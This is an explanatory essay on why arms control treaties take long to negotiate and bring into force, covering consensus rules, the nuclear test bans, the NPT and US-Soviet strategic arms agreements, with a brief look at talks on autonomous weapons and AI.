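# Why arms control treaties move slowly, and whether negotiations can be shortened for fast-moving technologies

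## How arms control treaties are negotiated, brought into force and changed

Arms control means that rival states agree to limit how many weapons they hold, which kinds they build or test, and how they use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for the US Congress, defines it broadly, as any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Disarmament is arms control in which states give up a weapon entirely.

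Some arms control treaties take far longer than others. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks. A ban on all nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, has still not entered into force. Governments are now discussing rules for biotechnology and artificial intelligence, which could advance by several generations during a ten-year delay. It therefore matters which steps take the most time and who can delay them.

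Arms control treaties go through most of the same steps as treaties on other subjects. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules. It defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so conventions, protocols and pacts can all be treaties. A state party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signing alone does not usually make a state a party.

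### From proposal to mandate

A government usually proposes a treaty, sometimes with the support of a campaign group, and tends to do so long before formal talks. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and found that most treaties had years or even decades of work behind them before negotiations opened. People had worked out definitions and inspection methods, then waited for political conditions to improve. Bennett also examined ten treaties, but chose them partly for wide ratification and good compliance, so the study cannot show how many equally well-prepared proposals failed.

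Negotiations begin when states agree on a mandate, which sets what a body may negotiate and whether the result may be legally binding. Diplomats fight hard over the verbs in a mandate because a body mandated only to "discuss" a weapon can meet for years without drafting a treaty. In November 2026, states at a conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva again agreed only to more talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the United States also resisted, and that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

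### The consensus rule and three forums

Russia could do this because the conference worked under the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. This requires less than unanimous support. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, point out that a state can dislike parts of a text, still join the consensus, and then put its reservations on the record. Some states now go further and "dissociate" themselves from passages they chose not to block. Ebo and Prizeman, who both work at the UN's disarmament office, also note that states sharing an objection can stay quiet while one delegation voices it, so a single state's objection may reflect the views of several.

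International law does not require consensus. Under the Vienna Convention, two-thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference can adopt a treaty text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Arms control diplomats usually prefer consensus, on the grounds that national security is at stake and that a treaty means little without the states that own the weapons. Some forums apply the consensus rule more strictly than others.

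The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and 60 others, has the strictest decision-making rules. The Rules of Procedure of the Conference on Disarmament (2003) require consensus for every decision, including procedural ones. Members must adopt an agenda at the start of each annual session, and then a programme of work. To have a working group draft a treaty, they must also set up the group and define its mandate. Any one member can block any of these steps. Amending the rules also requires consensus.

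According to Ebo and Prizeman, the Conference on Disarmament has not carried out substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Some members want a treaty ending the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs), others want a convention against nuclear weapons altogether, and others want legal guarantees that nuclear states will not attack states without such weapons. They have not found a programme of work that balances these aims. The Conference still meets, and its annual report for 2025 records 24 weeks in session and 29 formal plenary meetings.

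Pakistan, the last country to hold the presidency in 2026, defended the Conference's machinery. Its representative argued that when passengers on a bus cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly*. The argument has some merit, because the Conference negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 test ban under essentially the same rules, so the consensus rule can't be the whole explanation for the paralysis. But the rule is not neutral, since it lets any one of the 65 members block negotiations, and Pakistan has itself spent years refusing to let the fissile material talks begin.

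The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its parties meet to consider adding more protocols, and they too decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman credit the consensus rule with bringing in a wide range of states, including the major military powers, but acknowledge that it has made substantive progress difficult. Frustration with the rule helped push other states to negotiate bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW.

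The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its eightieth session. Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, but the Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty for states to sign, or call a conference that is free to vote. Supporters of a treaty can therefore proceed when consensus is blocked. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the final draft of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and the president of the negotiating conference ruled that there was no consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly had also adopted the 1996 test ban after consensus failed, with India voting against.

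Voting prevents a single state from blocking a treaty's text, but under the Vienna Convention the treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. When only a few states own a weapon, their consent matters most. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, but none of the nuclear-weapon states took part.

### Drafting, signature, ratification and entry into force

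Once a mandate exists, small groups do most of the drafting, some of them meeting informally and late at night. Bennett's interviewees stressed the importance of the chairperson, who often decides who sits in which group and puts together the final compromise text. Smaller delegations with few lawyers or technical experts struggle to keep up.

After the states adopt the text, they sign it. For most arms control treaties, signing does not bind a state to the treaty's terms. It does create an interim duty not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, which ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would give such notice for the Arms Trade Treaty, a step people call "unsigning".

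Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and it often needs the approval of a legislature. In the United States two-thirds of the Senate must agree, so 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty their own government negotiated. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) calls the two-thirds requirement the highest bar among democracies. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The paper adds that the longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely it is that a new government with different views will take office.

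By the ratification stage, a state that refuses to join a treaty can usually keep only itself out. One exception is a treaty between two countries, which either can block by not ratifying. The United States and Russia signed the START II nuclear treaty in 1993, but it never took effect. The other exception is a treaty that needs ratification by particular states before it can enter into force, or become law for its parties. Negotiators can set whatever conditions they like for entry into force, and they commonly require a certain number of ratifications from any states. If they set no conditions, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first. The 1996 test ban treaty comes close to that default because it requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, which gives each of them a veto.

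States that want to act sooner can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally stop doing so by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

### Review and amendment

The parties to many arms control treaties hold a review conference, often every five years, where they assess how the treaty is working and may agree on further steps. The conference normally produces a political document. Even a successful conference does not change the treaty's text.

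The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). After four weeks the draft was eight pages long, and one important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats at the talks said the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and never put the document forward for a decision. The rules would have allowed a vote after a 48-hour pause, with a two-thirds majority, but NPT parties have never adopted a decision that way. Ebo and Prizeman explain that most parties think a document without consensus would be politically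 weak.

Changing a treaty's obligations takes an amendment, which is much harder. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment is a new agreement and follows the same rules as the original. Every state that has consented to the treaty has a right to be told of the proposal and to join the negotiation. The amendment then binds a state only if that state consents to it, which for most means going back to the legislature. States that accept the amendment follow the new version among themselves and the old version with everyone else, so both versions can remain in force for years.

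So a one-line update can take as much political effort as the whole treaty did. But these rules are only defaults, and negotiators can write a simpler amendment procedure into the treaty from the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one for changing its lists of chemicals. Some shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

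### Four intervals

"How long did the treaty take?" is therefore several questions, and it helps to keep four intervals apart:

1. **First proposal to start of talks.** This is the time it takes to get a negotiating mandate. The starting date is often arguable, given how much quiet preparation Bennett describes.
2. **Start of talks to agreed text.** This is the negotiation proper.
3. **Agreed text to entry into force.** Here the legislatures set the pace, along with whatever conditions the negotiators wrote in.
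4. **New technology to changed rule.** This runs from the appearance of a weapon or technique to the moment a binding rule that covers it takes effect, through a new treaty or a change to an old one.

Different people control each interval, so a treaty can move quickly through one and very slowly through another. The Vienna Convention's negotiating conference, for example, opened in March 1968 and adopted the text 14 months later, in May 1969, but the convention did not enter into force until January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. Negotiators can also move delay from one interval to another. If they leave a hard question out of the text, they will finish sooner, but states will have to deal with it at ratification or when somebody wants an amendment.

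### What verification is for

Parties to a treaty use verification to check whether the others are complying. A state can do some of this from outside without permission, using national technical means such as satellites and seismometers. Methods that need access to sites range from routine visits to challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to a site where another party suspects a violation.

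According to the Congressional Research Service, monitoring can provide early warning of cheating. It also shows each side the size and make-up of the other's forces, which makes military planning easier and can reduce the temptation to strike first. Critics of arms control worry that one country will keep its word while others don't, and that nobody can make them comply.

Negotiators have many details to settle, including who may enter which buildings, with what equipment and after how much warning. Inspectors who come to count missiles may also see other secrets. Bennett concludes that trust makes a treaty more likely and the process smoother, but is not essential because states sign treaties that serve their interests.

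### Binding treaties and political declarations

States can skip much of this by making a political declaration instead. A party to a treaty in force must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A declaration carries no such legal duty, so states don't have to ratify it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form to avoid the US Senate. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are also non-binding. States sometimes settle for a non-binding agreement when they can't get a treaty. Governments first planned the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms as a negotiation on a binding instrument, but it ended with a political programme of action.

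The drawback of a declaration is that a government can easily abandon it. The first Trump administration abandoned the Iran deal without having to withdraw from a treaty. Treaties are more durable, but governments can leave them too. The same administration withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was fully binding, in 2019.

### The field in numbers

The fullest picture of this process comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. A group led by the peace researcher Magnus Öberg has catalogued arms control agreements dating back to 1817, when Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes. The catalogue covers the agreements, the weapons and facilities they concern, their verification mechanisms and the links between them. According to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and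 Agreements*, it was first released in June 2024, and an extended version followed in June 2025.

In April 2026 the Centre invited researchers to spend two days working with the data. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, parties can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight mechanism and is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

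Wan and colleagues call this a political choice, which is probably right for many of the agreements. But one of their headings presents the 40% as a share of all regulated weapons, which does not follow from a count of agreements. The count also gives a minor accord the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It includes agreements made long before any international inspectorate existed, so part of the 40% presumably reflects only the age of those agreements.

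Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 with no successor.

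## The nuclear test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States test nuclear weapons mainly to develop new designs, so a ban on testing was one of the first limits that Cold War governments discussed. The Soviet Union proposed one in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that both superpowers made such proposals mostly for propaganda. Public fear of radioactive fallout made it harder to treat a test ban as a propaganda issue. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill.

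### Earthquakes and inspections

In September 1957 the United States set off the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, in Nevada. It released no fallout, which pleased the weapons laboratories, but outsiders could detect it only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the difficulty of telling the two apart came to dominate the test-ban talks.

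Experts in 1958 accepted only one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant seismometer first moves up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. When the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement. Inspectors would then have to visit the site and look for radioactive debris.

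Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and recommended a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. They expected it to identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The rest would need inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (the Soviet figure) to 100 (the American one). The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to trigger one automatically, while the Soviet government wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

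Formal talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing. In January 1959 the American delegation presented new data from Nevada suggesting that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than the experts had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton test. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

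Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists had established that the true number was about zero. Romney had assumed that the world had 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when the modern figure is about 7,500. He had underestimated how well a network of stations could detect and identify them. In 1959, though, American seismologists had usable records from only three underground nuclear explosions.

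The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections. In February 1960 the United States accepted an annual quota in place of automatic inspections, and set it at about 20 in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered three that August and withdrew the offer in November 1961. The talks broke up two months later, after 353 meetings by Time's count.

American research had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, so the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections in late 1962. That December, Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, records that Dean had made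 the remarks in informal conversations without an interpreter.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, from 1963, records a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, explained that three inspections a year would in practice be two, because the United States would have to save one until nearly the end of the year. He added that, with only a few seismic stations on Soviet soil, inspectors would need to search 700 to 800 square kilometres around each suspicious event, flying low over the area and drilling if necessary. The Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin replied that two or three inspections were enough and that the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year.

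By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. This gap probably didn't prevent a complete test ban. Richards and Zavales judge that Congress would not have supported a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, yet governments took almost 30 more years to agree on a full ban. The uncertainty over earthquakes was real, but both governments also had other reasons to hold out. The political scientist James Fearon has interpreted early Cold War stalemates as hard bargaining of this kind.

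### Ten days in Moscow

Western leaders had repeatedly proposed getting around the problem by banning the tests that needed no inspection and still allowing underground tests. Eisenhower proposed a version of this in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so in 1961 and 1962. Soviet leaders refused each time, partly because the United States could continue testing underground. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides wanted to reduce tension. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea, and for the first time he did not insist on a pause in underground tests.

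Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to try for a complete ban first. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev ruled it out almost at once by refusing to agree "even to one single inspection". When Harriman said that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat the mice and leave the bacon.

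The partial ban avoided that argument. An explosion in the air produces radioactive debris, sound waves and radio waves that travel far beyond a country's borders, and water carries sound over long distances. Each side could therefore monitor the other with national technical means. An American panel had concluded in 1962, however, that tests in outer space or inland waters would be hard to detect, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later recalled that the military had warned of Soviet tests behind the moon. The negotiators accepted the risk and wrote a treaty of five short articles with no verification provisions.

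The three delegations started from a Western draft that was nearly a year old. On the third day the United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, stopped making the treaty conditional on a non-aggression pact. The delegations initialled the text on 25 July, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

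Negotiators could finish in ten days because they had already argued for almost five years and because they left underground tests, the one kind they disagreed about, out of the ban. To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Kimball and Boese add that by removing the fallout, the treaty removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. The quick deal may therefore have delayed a full ban, although without it people would have kept breathing fallout in the meantime.

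### A treaty with a 25-year term

Kennedy hoped that the partial ban would also slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964. At the United Nations in 1958, Ireland had proposed an agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and US Secretary of State Dean Rusk had raised the idea with allies in 1962. Negotiations on a text began in August 1965, when the United States submitted a draft to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament.

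The main dispute in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) concerned NATO, because the Soviet Union wanted to rule out any arrangement that would give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons. Once the United States had dropped plans for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, the two superpowers settled most of the text between themselves and presented identical drafts in August 1967. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. The five that had tested before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs but must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

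The superpowers' shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb helped speed up the talks, and so did two drafting decisions. First, the treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, so India, Israel and Pakistan could stay out without preventing it from taking effect. Second, the negotiators put off the details of inspection. The treaty obliges non-nuclear states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agency's board had a committee negotiate the standard terms only after the treaty was in force.

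The superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent, but Italy and West Germany, among others, were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons permanently on terms they could not revisit. The compromise was an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would hold a conference and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

That conference met in New York in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Non-nuclear states used it to obtain political commitments, including a promise to complete a full test ban by 1996 and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The 1996 deadline helped produce a treaty text that year. But once the NPT was permanent, non-nuclear states could no longer use its expiry as leverage.

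The Middle East resolution has caused disputes ever since. At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the zone. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference failed mainly over a sentence about Iran. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran also objected because the drafters had removed language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

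Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue deadlocked all three meetings, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues even if they can't ignore them. Focusing less on them might help, but the president of the 2026 conference spoke of difficulties with more than one section of the draft, so a deal on Iran might not have been enough. The president also called a third failure "disastrous", though it changed nothing legally.

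### The comprehensive ban

Work on a complete test ban resumed slowly. American, British and Soviet negotiators tried again between 1977 and 1980 and failed. The Conference on Disarmament set up a group on the subject in 1982, but its members could not agree on a mandate. This dispute blocked progress for years, according to *History of the Treaty* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

The end of the Cold War broke the deadlock. In late 1993 the UN General Assembly backed negotiations without opposition, and the Conference began them in January 1994. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that the talks made serious progress only after the NPT's extension in 1995, and that China and France strained them by announcing that they needed to carry out more tests first. In June 1996 the chairman, Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, presented a final draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty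 (CTBT).

An overwhelming majority of the Conference on Disarmament's members were ready to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but India blocked it. India objected mainly because the nuclear-weapon states had not committed to eliminating their weapons by a set date, and because it considered the conditions for entry into force unprecedented and contrary to customary international law.

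Those conditions made the treaty dependent on 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the Conference's work. Britain, China and Russia had insisted that the ban bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT but had nuclear weapons or could build them. India had already said it would not sign. It regarded the conditions as an attempt to force it to, which gave it another reason to block the text.

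The Conference's talks ended without consensus on 9 August. On 22 August Australia submitted the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The vote bypassed India's block in about a month, but the text still contained the entry-into-force clause, so the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify it. Of these, 26 had ratified by the end of 1999, according to the dates in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). Indonesia was the latest to ratify, in February 2012. The total is now 35, because Russia, which had ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023. Russia said it was matching the United States, which has signed but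 never ratified.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. Of the nine states concerned, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. By September 2025, 178 states had ratified it, and CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports one more ratification in 2026. The treaty would have been in force for decades if it had required almost any ordinary number of ratifications, rather than ratification by specific states.

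Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up an organisation in Vienna to build its monitoring system before the treaty became law. The system had 307 certified facilities by September 2025 and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. North Korea last tested in 2017, and no other country has openly tested since India and Pakistan did in 1998. The treaty has helped to maintain a norm against testing even though it is not in force.

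That norm came under strain in late 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In early 2026, American officials alleged that China had carried out a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020.

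The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic data on that event inconclusive. The association campaigns for the treaty, but the difficulty Kimball describes is the same one that arose in 1958. Distant instruments may be unable to tell whether a very small event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The CTBT allows short-notice on-site inspections to settle such questions, but only once it has entered into force. Kimball suggests that, until then, nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures to show that their remaining activities at former test sites comply with the treaty. As of October 2026, no state had openly resumed testing.

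The table shows the intervals for the three treaties. For the comprehensive ban, the start of talks means the start of the round that produced a text, because earlier rounds failed.

| Treaty | First proposal to start of talks | Start of talks to agreed text | Agreed text to entry into force | New technology to changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | May 1955 to October 1958: 3 years 5 months | October 1958 to July 1963: 4 years 9 months, the last round taking 10 days | July to October 1963: 11 weeks | First nuclear test (1945) to 1963: 18 years |
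| NPT | 1958 to August 1965: about 7 years | August 1965 to June 1968: 2 years 10 months | June 1968 to March 1970: 1 year 9 months | First nuclear test (1945) to 1970: about 25 years |
| Comprehensive test ban | May 1955 to January 1994: 38 years 8 months | January 1994 to September 1996: 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years | First contained underground test (1957): no binding rule in force after 69 years |

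The comprehensive ban had by far the most elaborate verification system of the three treaties, yet it took slightly less time to draft than the NPT. Nearly all the delay came before or after the talks.

### Thirty years without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since. It was next supposed to negotiate a ban on making fissile material for weapons, which would cap the number of bombs states could build. The General Assembly called for such a treaty by consensus in December 1993. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon secured agreement on a negotiating mandate that left the hard question of whether the treaty should also cover material states had already produced to the talks themselves.

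The Conference set up a committee to negotiate a fissile material treaty in August 1998, a few months after the Indian and Pakistani tests. The committee met for a few weeks, until the annual session ended, and members did not agree to revive it. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In 2004 the United States announced that nobody could effectively verify a fissile material treaty, a position it later reversed. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out.

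Pakistan objects that a ban on future production alone would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks. It also complains that the main nuclear exporting countries exempted India from their rules in 2008, which lets India import uranium for its power stations and save its own for bombs.

Critics of the consensus rule blame it for the deadlock. Their best evidence is from 2009, when 64 members were ready to begin and Pakistan alone stopped them. The rule let Pakistan prevent other states from starting to write a treaty, rather than only reject a finished one, so they could not find out whether a text might meet its concerns. The rule also makes obstruction easier, because a state that objects to a schedule of meetings attracts much less attention than one that votes against a treaty.

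Defenders say the rule only exposes a lack of political will. They can point out that the obstacle has changed over the years, from the dispute between China and the United States to Pakistan's objections, which suggests that several important states have not much wanted a fissile material treaty. Supporters could also have turned to the General Assembly, as they did with the test ban within two weeks of the collapse in Geneva. For fissile material, they have used the Assembly only to set up expert groups, in 2014 and 2017, with no power to negotiate. A treaty adopted by vote would not bind Pakistan, and some nuclear-weapon states would rather have no negotiations than negotiate where others could outvote them.

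Critics of the consensus rule are right that it is the reason no fissile material treaty has been drafted, since a General Assembly vote could start the drafting at any time. But the rule's defenders are right that a treaty drafted this way would not limit the arsenals of countries that stayed out. India and Pakistan could keep producing material for bombs until they chose to join.

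## American and Russian limits on strategic nuclear weapons

When the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) negotiated over their own arsenals, only two governments had to agree, compared with 65 in the Conference on Disarmament. Their talks still took between six months and nine years. Most of the talks covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other's homeland. The exception in the table is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which covered shorter-range, land-based missiles.

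| Agreement | Talks began | Signature | Entry into force | Start to signature | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 months | 4 months |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | Never | 79 months | – |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 months | 6 months |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 109 months | 40 months |
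| Moscow Treaty | November 2001 | May 2002 | June 2003 | 6 months | 12 months |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 months | 10 months |

The Moscow Treaty was the quickest to negotiate because it settled the least. According to the Congressional Research Service, President George W. Bush at first meant to cut American forces without a treaty and agreed to one only because Russia insisted. The time in the table runs from the November 2001 summit at which Bush announced the cuts. The treaty is two or three pages long. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by 31 December 2012, the day it was due to expire, but did not define a deployed warhead or provide for inspections. The two governments could accept this because START I, which had its own inspections, was still in force.

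SALT II took 79 months because the two sides were trying to set equal limits on very unequal forces. In November 1974, President Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a combined ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the talks then stalled over cruise missiles and whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had enough range to count toward the ceiling. In 1977, President Carter tried to replace the 1974 deal with deeper cuts, but the Soviet government refused. The negotiators moved the hardest questions into a protocol that would last about three years. Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, but asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

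The INF talks show that drafting may be only a small part of a long negotiation. President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that neither side should have any intermediate-range missiles, and the 1987 treaty says roughly that. In between, Soviet negotiators walked out for almost 16 months because the United States had begun deploying its own missiles in Western Europe. Rose Gottemoeller argues in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that the same deployment later persuaded Soviet leaders to sign, because they now faced the threat of a strike without warning on Moscow's command centres.

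### Counting silos from space

The United States first suggested a freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964. The Soviet Union was well behind and turned it down. By 1968 it had nearly caught up and agreed to talk, but then it invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin until November 1969, almost six years after the proposal.

By then both countries had been photographing each other from orbit for most of a decade. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes months to build and cannot be moved, and a missile submarine sits in a shipyard for years before it sails. Each side could therefore count the other's launchers without sending inspectors, so the negotiators avoided the dispute that had kept them from banning underground tests. The American government spent nine months preparing, and in July 1969 it set up a committee called the Verification Panel to work out which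 Soviet activities it could monitor.

SALT I gave this kind of monitoring legal protection. Article V of its agreement on offensive weapons allowed each side to use national technical means to check on the other. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. For example, a government was not allowed to blind a satellite or disguise a new silo, but it did not have to change its existing construction practices.

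Satellites did not help resolve the political disputes. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, Soviet negotiators wanted to count any weapon that could reach Soviet territory, including American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but not their own missiles aimed at Western Europe. They then proposed limiting only missile defences. The two governments broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to cover offensive weapons and missile defences in separate documents.

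The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side 100 interceptors at each of two sites. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons was to last five years and froze the number of launchers. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based missile launchers and have up to 710 on submarines. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,618 on land and have up to 950 on submarines.

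The Interim Agreement did not cover missiles on trucks and trains, which neither side had yet deployed. The United States wanted to ban them because satellites would have trouble counting them, but the Soviet Union refused, and the Americans could only put their objection on record.

### More warheads in the same silos

The United States accepted fewer launchers because it was ahead in a technology that SALT I did not limit. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. When the Air Force put three-warhead Minuteman III missiles into 550 existing silos, it gained 1,100 warheads without changing its launcher count.

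The Soviet Union soon did the same with bigger missiles, and each side eventually had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. *SALT II*, an official Defense Department history, records the criticism that the SALT agreements made the arms race worse by leaving MIRVs and modernisation unrestricted.

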